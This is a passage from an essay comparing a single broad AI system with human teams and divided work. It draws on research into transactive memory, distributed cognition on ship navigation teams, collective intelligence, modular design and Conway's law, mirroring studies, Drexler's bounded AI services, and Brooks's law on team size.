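Swanson later proposed other links, including one between magnesium and migraine. He was a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training, but he could see that two sets of articles belonged together without mastering either field. This is encouraging for a system with wide but not especially deep knowledge. But Swanson had to read titles carefully to make the suggestion, and doctors had to run a 17-week trial to test it, so a system that is better at finding connections might speed up only the first part of the work.

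Choosing among the possible links is also a problem. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004) describes a program that looked for indirect links of this kind and ranked them by how many intermediate subjects each pair shared. The program ranked fish oil 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium 166th for migraine. A more elaborate measure ranked them lower, at 1,512th and 458th. A system that understood the physiology might rank them better, but it would need good judgement as well as a long list of combinations.

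Perhaps for this reason, researchers have been slow to adopt the approach. *EpiphaNet*, which presents a later tool for finding such links, notes that Swanson's ideas were popular with information scientists but had made little headway in biomedical research.

### What the argument needs to be true

One mind has a large advantage only if handoffs lose a lot of information in practice. The data processing inequality holds even when handoffs lose nothing. If experts usually pass on 99 per cent of what matters, or quickly recover what they left out, a single mind gains little by avoiding handoffs.

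For this argument to hold, the information lost between groups must also affect the result. An engineer who designs a spacecraft's heaters doesn't need to know how the transistors were made, so it does no harm if she never learns this. A project could lose most details between groups and still succeed, as long as each group received the few facts it needed.

Finally, a model has to apply facts from one field to problems in another without someone pointing out the connection. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton was delighted that an AI had proved one of Paul Erdős's theorems with a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply, although the theorem and the method both belonged to mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Hinton that people build a mental model of the world through experience, while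 language models memorise the internet. If Marcus is right, a model could contain the facts of every field and still miss cases where a fact from one changes the answer in another.

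## The case for the team as the unit that thinks

Hinton and Patel treat conversation as a slow channel between the minds that do the thinking. Other researchers, mostly in psychology and anthropology, count the conversation as part of the thinking. In their view, a good team remembers and calculates as a unit. If so, comparing a broad AI system with a single specialist would be misleading, because the specialist is only part of the mind that does the work.

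### A directory of who knows what

People in groups often rely on each other's memories. In a household, one partner may keep track of the bills and the other of the children's school, and each can ask the other. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this *transactive memory*, a group's shared knowledge of who knows what, which lets members use knowledge they do not hold. A group encodes a fact when one member learns it and the others notice who knows it. That member stores the fact, and the others retrieve it by asking.

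Wegner compared such groups to computers linked in a network, and identified three jobs both must do. Members must keep their directory up to date by learning who knows what. They must allocate new information to someone, ideally the person who already deals with that subject. They must also coordinate retrieval by working out whom to ask. On a spacecraft project, a new radiation test result would go to the electronics engineers. The trajectory planners would not need to remember the result, only who had it.

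A directory of who knows what lets a group divide up its learning, but the division that saves the most learning is also the most fragile. Suppose a job requires 300 facts. Three people who divide them equally learn 100 each, plus a short list of who covers what. If one of them leaves, the group loses 100 facts and part of the list becomes useless. The group can protect itself by giving every fact to two people, but then each person has to learn 200.

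If Wegner is right, people with the same training should do better work when they know one another's strengths. Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, tested this by teaching people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in same-sex groups of three, first to recall the procedure and then to build a radio. People who had trained in a group stayed in that group, while those who had trained alone joined new ones. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios.

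These groups had also already started getting to know each other, which might have helped for reasons unrelated to memory. To find out what had made the difference, Liang and colleagues studied videotapes of the groups at work for signs of transactive memory, such as members remembering different parts of the assembly and trusting each other's knowledge of radios. They concluded that group training had helped mainly by developing transactive memory. The videotape evidence is weaker than the comparison between the two kinds of training, because people who are at ease with one another may both trust each other more and work better.

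Lewis and Herndon (2011) later reviewed laboratory and workplace studies and found a consistently positive relationship between transactive memory and performance. *Transactive Memory Systems, Learning, and Learning Transfer* adds that the benefit can extend beyond the original job. Groups that already had a transactive memory and had done two tasks of the same kind were more likely to understand the principles behind those tasks. In workplaces it is harder to tell cause from effect, since successful teams may stay together longer and so learn more about each other.

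*Transactive Memory Systems* (2013) argues that such a group has an emergent memory of its own, which depends on how the members are organised as well as on what each remembers. The radio experiment fits this description. But critics who reanalysed several experiments on group memory concluded that the groups had remembered more than individuals but had not pooled everything their members knew. Members also often fail to mention facts that only they know.

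Another weakness of a directory is that it helps only people who know there is a question to ask. A trajectory planner on Europa Clipper who had never heard that damaged transistors recover would have had no reason to ask an electronics engineer how long recovery takes. Copies of one language model share general facts like this, so they would need a directory mainly to track which agent had read which of the project's test reports.

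### How a navigation team finds a ship's position

In 1984 Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist working for the US Navy, began studying how sailors navigate large ships. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) treats the whole navigation team as "a cognitive and computational system", although he had expected to write about how individuals think. His work became the standard example of *distributed cognition*, the view that people and their tools can together form one system that remembers and computes.

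The ship, which Hutchins calls the *Palau*, is a helicopter carrier. As it moves through San Diego harbour, a team of up to ten people works out its position, usually every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe the steps in *Review Symposium*. Two observers stand on opposite sides of the ship. At a signal over the intercom, they sight three landmarks through an alidade, a telescopic sight that also shows the landmark's direction, or bearing, on a scale from the gyrocompass. Each bearing is a three-digit number of degrees clockwise from north, such as 035 for 35 degrees.

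The observers report the angle to each landmark over the intercom. A recorder on the bridge logs the angles and repeats them aloud for the plotter, who sets each one on a tool like a protractor and draws a line on the chart through that landmark. The ship must be somewhere along this line. The lines from three landmarks cross to form a small triangle, which the plotter takes as the ship's position.

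The direction that an observer sees through a telescope becomes a spoken number, a written number, an angle on a tool and then a pencil line on the chart. The observers only have to see the landmarks, and the plotter can work out where the ship is without looking at them. The chart makes the plotter's job much easier, because finding the same point from the numbers alone would take trigonometry.

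The third line provides a check. Any two lines that aren't parallel will cross, so two bearings produce a position even if one is wrong. Suppose an observer misreads the bearing of a landmark two nautical miles away by 10 degrees. The plotter's line will miss the ship's true position by 2 × sin 10°, or about 0.35 nautical miles (640 metres). The three lines will form a large triangle instead of nearly meeting at a point, so the plotter can tell that there is a mistake, but not which bearing is wrong.

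Such mistakes are common. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, observed teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of the errors. The team was far more reliable than its members, and it produced a checked position every few minutes, which none of them did alone. Hutchins (1993), in *Learning to navigate*, describes achievements of this kind as "not attributable to any individual".

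A team can even reorganise itself without anyone designing the new arrangement. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how a navigation team coped when a breakdown disabled a vital instrument as the ship was entering harbour. After a rather chaotic search, the team settled into a new division of the calculations. Some of this was deliberate, but much of it arose as each person adjusted to the demands of his own job, and the team was using the solution before any of its members understood it.

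### What the ship leaves out

Most of the time, however, one person navigates the ship alone. According to Seifert and Hutchins, the full team takes over when the ship has little room to manoeuvre, because the calculations may then be too much for one person. The team is therefore needed mainly for speed, and to look out from both sides of the ship. At 10 knots, a ship covers about 300 metres a minute, so a lone navigator who took a minute between sightings would be drawing lines from three different places. Cameras connected to one computer could avoid this problem, so the example doesn't show that the work needs several minds.

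The team's ability to catch errors also depends on its members knowing each other's jobs. Novices start by taking bearings and later move on to recording and plotting, which is the same order in which information moves through the team. A plotter who receives a strange bearing has usually taken bearings himself and can guess what went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins describe a novice whose ship was west of its harbour at noon and had to return by four o'clock. He was asked how much further west to go, and he marked a point four hours' travel from the harbour. A more experienced sailor who was watching saw at once that the ship would reach that point too late to get back by four.

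He could correct the novice because he knew how to do the calculation. If the ship was one hour from harbour at noon, for example, it could continue west for an hour and a half and then take two and a half hours to return. Specialists on large engineering projects share less knowledge of each other's work. An electronics engineer on a spacecraft project has rarely worked as a trajectory planner first, and may not be able to tell whether a planner's figure is plausible. So the navigation team is better evidence for having colleagues with broad, overlapping knowledge than for dividing a project among pure specialists.

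Specialisation caused some of the team's errors. The bearing observers often read out numbers without thinking about the direction each one stood for, so they missed mistakes they could have recognised and passed them on to the plotter. Seifert and Hutchins suggested giving the observers a display of the full circle of directions, so that an implausible reading would stand out. A single navigator who took the bearing and plotted it would have had the direction in mind from the start, but nobody else would have been there to notice when he was tired.

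Turnover is another problem. Experienced sailors leave and novices replace them, so the team has to keep rebuilding its skills while it runs the ship. Schools can teach the individual tasks, but people generally learn to work together only on the job. Teams of AI agents need not have this problem. If a developer can copy a team that has worked well, as Patel imagines, no member will leave and take part of the directory away.

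### Do groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor, general intelligence, which typically accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups. In two experiments with 699 people, they gave each group tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip, followed by a more complex final task.

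| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 40 groups of three | 152 groups of two to five |
| Final task | Checkers against a computer | Architectural design |
| Variation in scores explained by the main factor | 43% | 44% |
| Variation explained by the next factor | 18% | 20% |
| Effect of the group factor on the final task | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Effect of members' average intelligence on the final task | 0.08 | 0.05 |

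An effect of 0.51 means that if two groups had the same average intelligence, the one that was one standard deviation higher on the factor did about half a standard deviation better on the final task. The effects of average intelligence were too small to distinguish from zero, and the cleverest member's intelligence didn't help much either.

Groups scored higher on the factor when their members were better at reading other people's emotions (a correlation of 0.26). They scored lower when a few people dominated the conversation (−0.41), although only some groups wore the badges that recorded who was speaking. Groups with more women also did better, largely because women scored higher on the test of reading emotions. If these results are right, a group's ability depends a good deal on how its members interact, so choosing the cleverest people is not enough.

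Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, argued that there was not enough evidence to conclude that the factor exists. The data from the first experiment leave room for doubt. The factor accounts for about 74 per cent of the variation in scores on one set of puzzles but only 14 per cent in brainstorming. The three strongest correlations between tasks are all among those puzzles, typing a text as a group and planning the shopping trip. Groups might do well on all three by following instructions carefully, which is useful but narrower than general intelligence.

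Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) responded to the criticism in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. The evidence has since become more complicated. Across 21 experiments, groups showed a single factor on well-structured tasks but not on ill-structured ones. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) combined data from 22 studies and 1,356 groups and found strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors, which they interpret as collective memory, attention and reasoning.

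The factor may therefore be real and still do little to predict how well a team will design a spacecraft. Such work is ill-structured, and the tasks in the 2010 experiments didn't require members to combine years of training in different fields. The groups in the first experiment also worked together for no more than five hours, which gave them little time to learn who knew what.

### Intelligence in societies and tools

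François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, extended the argument from teams to whole societies in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He was responding to the idea that a machine slightly cleverer than people could design a cleverer one, which could design one cleverer still. He argued that a human brain achieves little by itself. People think using language, books and tools that earlier generations made, so most human intelligence lies outside any one brain, in civilisation as a whole. Improving a single brain would therefore improve only one part of the system.

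Language models complicate the argument because developers train them on much of the written record that Chollet had in mind. A model's weights therefore hold a good deal of what he placed outside the individual. But the written record leaves out some skills, and it can't test a new idea such as Swanson's.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) applies the social view to AI. The sociologist James Evans, who co-wrote the work on small teams and disruptive science, wrote it with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, and Benjamin Bratton. They argue that intelligence has always been plural and social, and they expect the next great advance to resemble a growing city more than a single enormous mind.

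Part of their case comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas wrote with Junsol Kim and other colleagues. Reasoning models are language models that write out their working at length before they answer. The researchers compared the working of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with text from ordinary chat models. The reasoning models' text contained more questions and answers, more changes of viewpoint and more disagreements that were later resolved, much as if several people with different expertise were talking. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, and these conversational passages became more frequent. Models they had first trained on example conversations also improved faster.

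These results suggest that looking at a problem from several viewpoints helps a model reach the right answer, but the viewpoints did not need separate minds. All the voices came from one set of weights and shared one context window, so nothing was lost in passing work between them. A single system may therefore get some of the benefits of a discussion without the handoffs, which supports the case for one mind at least as much as the case for teams. However, the voices may share the same mistakes, and none of them can add information about a project that isn't already in the context window.

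## The case for dividing the work so that nobody needs to know it all

Hutchins's navigators pool their knowledge by talking, and Patel's AI firm would pool it in one system. A third group of thinkers, mostly engineers and people who study organisations, would rather avoid the need to pool it. They favour *modular design*, which means dividing a system into parts that people can build separately as long as they keep to agreed interfaces. If the divisions are in the right places, each group needs to know very little about the other parts. A lamp maker doesn't have to understand power stations, because the plug and the voltage are standard.

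### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon gave the classic argument for building things this way. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches had about 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch fell apart whenever he put it down to answer the phone. Hora made stable units of ten parts, joined ten of these into a larger unit, and joined ten of the larger units into a watch. When he answered the phone, he lost only his work on the unit in his hands.

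Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the phone rings while either man is adding a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, and the chance of that is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. Hora needs only ten in a row, and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. He has to complete 111 units for each watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but he finishes nine out of ten at the first attempt.

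Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. This is too high, because he counted only five parts' worth of work for each of Hora's attempts, and most run to the full ten. An exact calculation gives a ratio of about 2,000, with Tempus making about 2.3 million additions per finished watch and Hora about 1,170.

The result depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of a call drops to 0.1 per cent, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. If nobody ever calls, he is slightly faster, because he makes 1,000 additions and Hora makes 1,110. Simon used the story mainly to explain why living things have parts within parts, and warned against taking his number seriously. But the story does suggest that modules help people who lose their place, and that a mind that never did would not need them. An engineer who forgets half of a design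 between meetings is in Tempus's position, and so is a language model that has to summarise its work whenever its context window fills.

Even a very capable mind would benefit from dividing up a search. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can solve the dials one at a time and needs about 500. But this works only if the problem can be divided. If the dials don't click, he learns nothing about any one of them until all ten are right.

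### Systems that nearly come apart

Simon thought most complex systems do divide, at least roughly. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. He pictured a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm within hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature.

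Simon's table for eight cubicles in three rooms lists the rate, *r*ᵢⱼ, at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. Of the 28 pairs of cubicles, only seven share a room. For the other 21, the rate is zero or below some small limit. In such a system, each group of parts behaves almost independently in the short run. In the long run, it depends on the other groups only through totals or averages. One thermometer per room is then enough to predict how the building's temperature will change.

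Engineering projects rely on the same simplification. A heater designer needs to know how much heat a box of electronics gives off, but can ignore what each transistor contributes.

Simon also saw that an outline of a system can include the relations among its main parts and the details inside each part, but it tends to lose information about how a detail in one part affects a detail in another. The solution to Europa Clipper's problem depended on such a connection, between the way damaged transistors recover and the timing of the spacecraft's orbit.

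Simon was also unsure how much near-decomposability is a property of the world and how much it reflects the limits of the people studying it. People may overlook important systems that don't divide neatly, because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than people have. He thought the advantages of stable parts were at least half of the explanation. To the extent that human limits explain the rest, a mind with more capacity might find good designs that engineers have never considered because no team could have divided the work.

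### Hiding decisions that might change

Simon's argument leaves open where designers should put the boundaries. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) proposed that software designers list the decisions that are likely to change and give each one to a single module that hides it from the rest. Other modules can use what that module provides, but they can't rely on how it works. He called this *information hiding*.

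His example was a program that makes an index. It takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and sorts all the versions alphabetically. From "red wine glass" it also makes "wine glass red" and "glass red wine", so a reader can look the line up under any of its words.

Most programmers would divide the job by steps, with one module to read the lines, another to shift the words, and others to sort and print the results. All these modules work directly on the same stored text, so the people writing them must agree exactly how the computer stores it. Parnas instead divided the program by design decisions. One module stores the lines, and the others must call it to get any character they need. He then went through five decisions that a programmer might later want to change.

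| Decision | Modules to change if divided by steps | Modules to change if divided by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One | One |
| Keeping all the lines in the computer's main memory | All | One |
| Packing characters four to a unit of memory | All | One |
| Keeping an index of the shifted lines instead of full copies | Three | One |
| Sorting the whole list at once | At least two | One |

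The finished program could be identical under either division, but the better one would help the people who write and change the program. They could start working separately much earlier, because they would need to agree only on the names of some functions and the kinds of data these take, instead of on detailed tables.

The example is small, since a good programmer could write the whole index program in a week or two, and Parnas admitted that he was treating it as if it were a large project. He also claimed that his version is easier to understand, but wrote that this was a subjective judgement. Hiding a decision also helps only if the designers guess correctly what will change. Parnas himself made what he classed as a design error when he specified the order in which the shifted lines would appear, which ruled out versions of the program that produced them already in alphabetical order.

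### Why designs resemble organisations

If each module has its own group, the boundaries between modules also become boundaries between people. The programmer Melvin Conway argued in 1968 that divisions between people also shape the product. He wrote that organisations are "constrained to produce designs which are copies of the communication structures of these organizations", in an article reprinted in Softpanorama's *Conway law*. Conway recalls that the Harvard Business Review had rejected the article because he hadn't proved this claim. Fred Brooks later cited the article in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his well-known book on software projects, and called the idea *Conway's law*.

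Conway compares a diagram of the system with a diagram of the organisation. In the first, each part is a point, and a line joins any two parts that have an interface. In the second, each group is a point, and a line joins any two groups that communicate. Conway matches each part to the group that designed it. If parts *x* and *y* have an interface, their designers must have agreed on it, so either the two groups communicated or one group designed both parts. If *x* and *y* have no interface, their designers had nothing to negotiate. Every line in the first diagram therefore corresponds to a line in the second or falls within a single group. Mathematicians call a structure-preserving match like this a homomorphism. When every part has its own group, the two diagrams have the same structure.

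Conway gave the example of a research organisation that assigned eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate a programming language into instructions for a computer. Five people wrote the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and the other three wrote the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three.

The argument covers only the interfaces that designers intend, but parts can also affect each other when their designers haven't negotiated an interface. Clipper's route determines how much radiation its electronics receive, whether or not the trajectory planners speak to the electronics engineers. In an organisation that didn't connect those two groups, nobody would be managing that effect.

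Conway argued that every act of delegation rules out some designs, because the people who would have to cooperate on them no longer talk to each other. From experience, he expected two well-chosen people working for a year to design a better system than a hundred people working for a week. If a single mind designed everything, all the parts would match the same point in the second diagram, and the shape of the organisation would no longer rule out any designs. Splitting the work among many AI agents would bring back the boundaries between designers. Conway's law therefore supports the single-mind view about as well as it supports careful division.

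### Testing the match

Researchers say an organisation *mirrors* its product when the people who communicate with each other are the ones whose parts of the product depend on each other. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, tested this idea on pairs of software products that did the same job. In each pair, a company had developed one product, and a much looser community had developed the other as open-source software, which anyone may read and modify. The community's product was more modular in every pair. The two products differed by up to a factor of six in how far a change in one component could spread to others.

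This fits Conway's law, but volunteers may also prefer to join projects that are already modular, because they can contribute without learning the whole program. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) mentions a case that suggests this. Open-source developers rejected Netscape's Mozilla code because it was too complex, and a team at the company then made it more modular. The team was tightly knit, but evidently that didn't stop it from producing a modular design.

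Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of mirroring, of which 68 examined whether it occurs.

| Subject of the studies | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Work within a firm | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| How firms manage knowledge | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances between firms | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **All studies of firms and industries** | **35** | **11** | **4** |
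| Open collaborative projects | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Mirroring is normal in companies, where 70 per cent of the studies found clear evidence of it, but not in open projects, most of which develop software. The counts depend on how Colfer and Baldwin classified the studies, and they acknowledge that this was partly subjective.

Mirroring might be common without being a good idea. Another 64 studies looked at how well firms performed, some of which contributed more than one result. Mirrored organisations did well in 21 studies and badly in six. Organisations that did not mirror their products did badly in ten, all because they had divided the product into modules before they understood how its parts affected each other. But 13 studies found unmirrored organisations that did well, often because separate firms had built enough trust to work closely on a difficult product.

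In the remaining 20 studies, firms practised what Colfer and Baldwin call partial mirroring. They divided the tasks in the usual way but made sure that some people knew about more than their own. Chrysler, for example, outsourced the Jeep Cherokee's windscreen wipers and gave the supplier a written specification. The supplier misunderstood parts of it, the design failed, and the two firms had to start again. On the second attempt, which succeeded, their engineers met in person and phoned each other daily.

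Partial mirroring did well in all 20 studies, but Colfer and Baldwin suspect that researchers mostly choose successful firms to study, so there may be failures that nobody has written up. They recommend partial mirroring particularly where technology is changing fast and systems are becoming more complex, because designers then don't yet know all the ways in which the parts interact. Leo (2022), in *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, studied 173 firms that put together computer systems and found that they mirrored less when their customers demanded high performance or reliability. The study doesn't establish that these firms did better as a result, but the same demands apply to spacecraft.

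These findings weaken the claim that nobody needs broad knowledge. The firms at the centre of complex projects act as integrators, and they know a good deal about parts they pay others to make. The evidence suggests that dividing the work well reduces how much an integrator has to know but doesn't remove the need for one.

### Would a larger mind need fewer boundaries?

Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to conserve "scarce cognitive resources". People who work on closely connected parts talk to each other often and can safely ignore most of what happens elsewhere. Simple systems don't need it, because people can understand them as a whole. But how simple a system is depends on who is trying to understand it. If an AI system could grasp a whole aircraft as easily as an engineer grasps a bicycle pump, it might have little reason to divide the aircraft's design among groups. This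 extrapolates from Colfer and Baldwin's argument, which was about human organisations.

Open-source projects offer some support for the idea that people need fewer boundaries between their tasks when they can easily inspect the whole product. Contributors can all see the code, change it, find out at once whether it still works, and go back to an earlier version if a change does damage. They often seem to coordinate by looking at the current state of the program instead of talking to each other, much as ants respond to trails left by other ants. In one project, developers in different parts of the world changed the same module on the same day. AI agents working on shared code have the same advantage. Spacecraft designers have less of it, because their tests are slow and they can't restore an earlier version of a probe after launch.

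A large mind would still have reasons to use modules. A program divided by Parnas's method needs fewer alterations when a decision changes, which saves any programmer work and leaves fewer places to make a mistake. Separate modules are also easier to test and replace. So a larger mind would probably still divide its designs, but with fewer or different boundaries.

### When the links between parts change

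A good division of labour lets people ignore most of the project, which can be a problem when the division becomes out of date. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) studied *architectural innovation*, which changes the links between a product's parts but may change the parts themselves very little. They looked at makers of photolithographic equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns on computer chips. According to Colfer and Baldwin, they found that established firms whose organisations closely mirrored their existing products couldn't adopt architectural innovations, and in some cases couldn't even see why they were better.

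Suppose, for example, that a new design lets software correct small errors that the lens previously had to avoid. The lens group hears about a slightly cheaper lens, and the software group hears about a slightly longer program. Neither change looks important, and nobody is responsible for noticing that the whole machine could now work differently.

Colfer and Baldwin found the same trap elsewhere. In American construction, specialist firms each do one part of a building, and the industry has struggled to adopt improvements that require several of them to change together. In aviation, firms that relied on working relationships from an earlier design missed flaws that grounded two fleets of aircraft. In the bicycle industry, an integrated design overtook a modular one when Shimano introduced a superior set of gears and other drive parts designed to work together. Demand for separately made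 parts collapsed, and specialist firms left the market.

In all seven industry studies in the table, however, a more modular design replaced a less modular one, and the industry then broke up into specialists. Architectural innovation is still where a broad mind would have its clearest advantage over a well-divided organisation, because it could reconsider the boundaries themselves. But it would have to look for such changes, and a system trained on the records of existing industries might take the usual boundaries for granted too.

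### Many bounded AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed an AI version of this approach in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected advanced AI to be a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a document or checking a design, with limited time and resources. Together, these "comprehensive AI services" could do anything that a single general agent could. They could also develop new services, so the collection could keep growing. Drexler thought this would be safer than the single agent people had often imagined, which would pursue its own goals in every field, because people could get the benefits without building such a system.

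Drexler's services have bounded tasks but can have broad knowledge. A translation service only translates, but it needs some knowledge of medicine, law and cookery to translate texts on those subjects well. Many services could therefore run on one language model and share its general knowledge.

Developers could also redraw the boundaries between services more easily than a company can reorganise its staff, which would help them respond to an architectural innovation. But a person or system with a view of the whole project would first have to notice that the boundaries were in the wrong place.

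A broad mind's advantage over a well-divided project depends on how often important connections cross the boundaries designers have drawn, and on whether integrators usually find them in time. It also depends on how much time and money large projects spend on coordination, since that is the most a single mind could save by avoiding it. Supporters of the single-mind view assume that a language model will apply what it knows about one field to a problem in another without being prompted to do so, an assumption that experiments can test. Supporters of the team view expect separate people to catch errors that would get past one mind, however much it knew. If they are right, removing all of a project's boundaries would weaken its protection against mistakes.

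## How the cost of coordination grows with the size of a team

Each person may lose more time to coordination as a team grows. Software engineers have argued about this for fifty years, since a famous IBM project ran late. If so, a broad AI system that avoided coordination might save little compared with a team of five but a great deal compared with an organisation of a thousand.

### IBM's late operating system

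Brooks (1975) summarized his best-known conclusion in *The Mythical Man-Month* as *Brooks's law*: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He drew it from work on OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, which he began managing in 1964. More than 1,000 people worked on it at its peak, and it probably took 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. It was late, used more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. Brooks had added programmers when the project fell behind, and he came to believe that this had delayed it further.

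Brooks gave three reasons. Newcomers need training, which takes experienced staff away from their own work. More people also means more communication. Finally, some tasks can't be divided. Debugging is often like this, because programmers may have to fix one error before they can find the next. As a rule of thumb, Brooks allowed a third of a schedule for planning, a sixth for writing code and half for testing. If doubling the number of coders halved the time spent writing code, the whole schedule would shrink by only a twelfth.

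*The Mythical Man-Month* illustrates Brooks's law with three people who have four months to do 12 person-months of work. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one. That leaves two months for the remaining nine person-months of work, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two do two person-months of work. The five trained people then have one month to do the remaining seven person-months of work, plus any extra work from dividing the job five ways instead of three. Brooks concluded that they would finish as late as if nobody had joined.

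Training alone doesn't explain why adding people makes a late project later. In Brooks's example, once the newcomers were trained, five people could do the remaining seven person-months of work in 1.4 months and finish after about 4.4 months in total. The original three people would have needed five months. The newcomers therefore delay the project only if redividing the work and testing it again adds more than three person-months. Brooks expected this extra work to be substantial but gave no figure, and he admitted that his law was an outrageous oversimplification.

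### Counting pairs

A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can talk to *n* − 1 others and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice. A team of two has one pair, a team of three has three, and a team of four has six. If everyone's work affects everyone else's, the time spent on communication grows roughly with the square of the team's size, while the total time available grows only in proportion to the team's size.

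Suppose everyone on a team of *n* people works 40 hours a week and spends one of those hours coordinating with each of the others. The team then has 40*n* − *n*(*n* − 1) hours a week left for the work itself.

| Team | Pairs who talk | Hours lost | Hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people in one group | 45 | 90 | 310 |
| 20 people in one group | 190 | 380 | 420 |
| 40 people in one group | 780 | 1,560 | 40 |
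| 20 people in four teams of five | 46 | 92 | 708 |
| 40 people in eight teams of five | 108 | 216 | 1,384 |

In a hypothetical team, each person has 40 hours to work, and each pair of people needs two of the team's hours to coordinate. The twenty-first person adds no working time, because coordinating with the other twenty takes 40 hours, and each person after that reduces the total. Twenty people would have 420 hours left for work, while forty would have only 40. The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If each pair needed only one hour, forty people would have 820 hours left, compared with 610 for twenty.

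Dividing the twenty people into four teams that communicate only through their leads leaves ten pairs in each team and six among the leads. This saves 288 hours a week because 144 pairs never talk. The figure of 708 hours is correct only if those pairs never need to talk, or if the leads pass on everything that matters without taking any more time. A question from an engineer in one team to an engineer in another goes to her own lead, then to the other lead, then to the person who can answer it, and may lose detail at each of these three handoffs.

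Modular design makes such questions rarer, but the leads still have to recognise the ones that matter. On Europa Clipper, the trajectory planner and the electronics engineer could easily have been one of the 144 pairs. When such people need each other's knowledge, talking uses up some of the saved hours, but if they don't talk, the resulting mistake harms the project later.

Brooks wanted to organise large projects in a similar way. Two hundred people would work in 20 teams of ten, each with a chief programmer who designed that team's part, so only the 20 chief programmers would need to coordinate. He also considered giving the whole project to one team of ten excellent programmers. Even if each was seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and needing less communication made them seven times more productive again, they would still have taken about ten years to produce OS/360, by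 which time it might have been obsolete.

A fast enough AI system could avoid this dilemma by doing the work of many people without dividing it up. But if its speed came from running many agents in parallel, the agents would have to coordinate too.

One person working alone would not avoid all the extra cost of a large system either. Brooks estimated that a program costs at least three times as much if it has to work as part of a system. Its programmers must follow precise interfaces, keep within a fixed share of the computer's memory, and test it with the other parts in every expected combination. A single programmer who wrote all the parts could skip some of the negotiation but would still have to do most of the testing.

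### Tests of Brooks's law

Many managers add staff to late projects anyway. McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, cites a British study in which about half of the managers of badly overrunning projects had done so. McConnell had often repeated Brooks' law but came to think it was wrong. He thought it absurd that newcomers to a two-month-old project would need a month of training. He also argued that most software estimates are far too low, so when a project misses its revised date, nobody can tell whether the newcomers delayed it or the date was never realistic.

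McConnell agreed that adding people eventually becomes counterproductive, but thought this happened later than Brooks claimed. He argued that a team that thinks it is three weeks from finishing is often six months away, which gives newcomers plenty of time to learn the job and help. He offered no measurements to show when adding people becomes counterproductive. A post in Communications of the ACM calls Brooks's law valid only as a description of bad management, because managers who add people should also reorganise the work.

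Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick simulated software projects and found that adding people to a late one always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. Brooks deferred to their work in the anniversary edition of his book. Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* also cites a 1999 study by Hsia, Hsu and Kung, who found a delay only when certain tasks had to follow one another. These results are compatible with Brooks's reasons, but they limit his law to some late projects.

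Real projects provide more data on output than on lateness. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) studied 201 open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. It counted everyone who had contributed code during a 42-week period and measured their output in eight ways, such as the number of lines they changed. When a team doubled in size, average output per person fell by 22 to 30 per cent, so the doubled team would still produce 40 to 56 per cent more in total.

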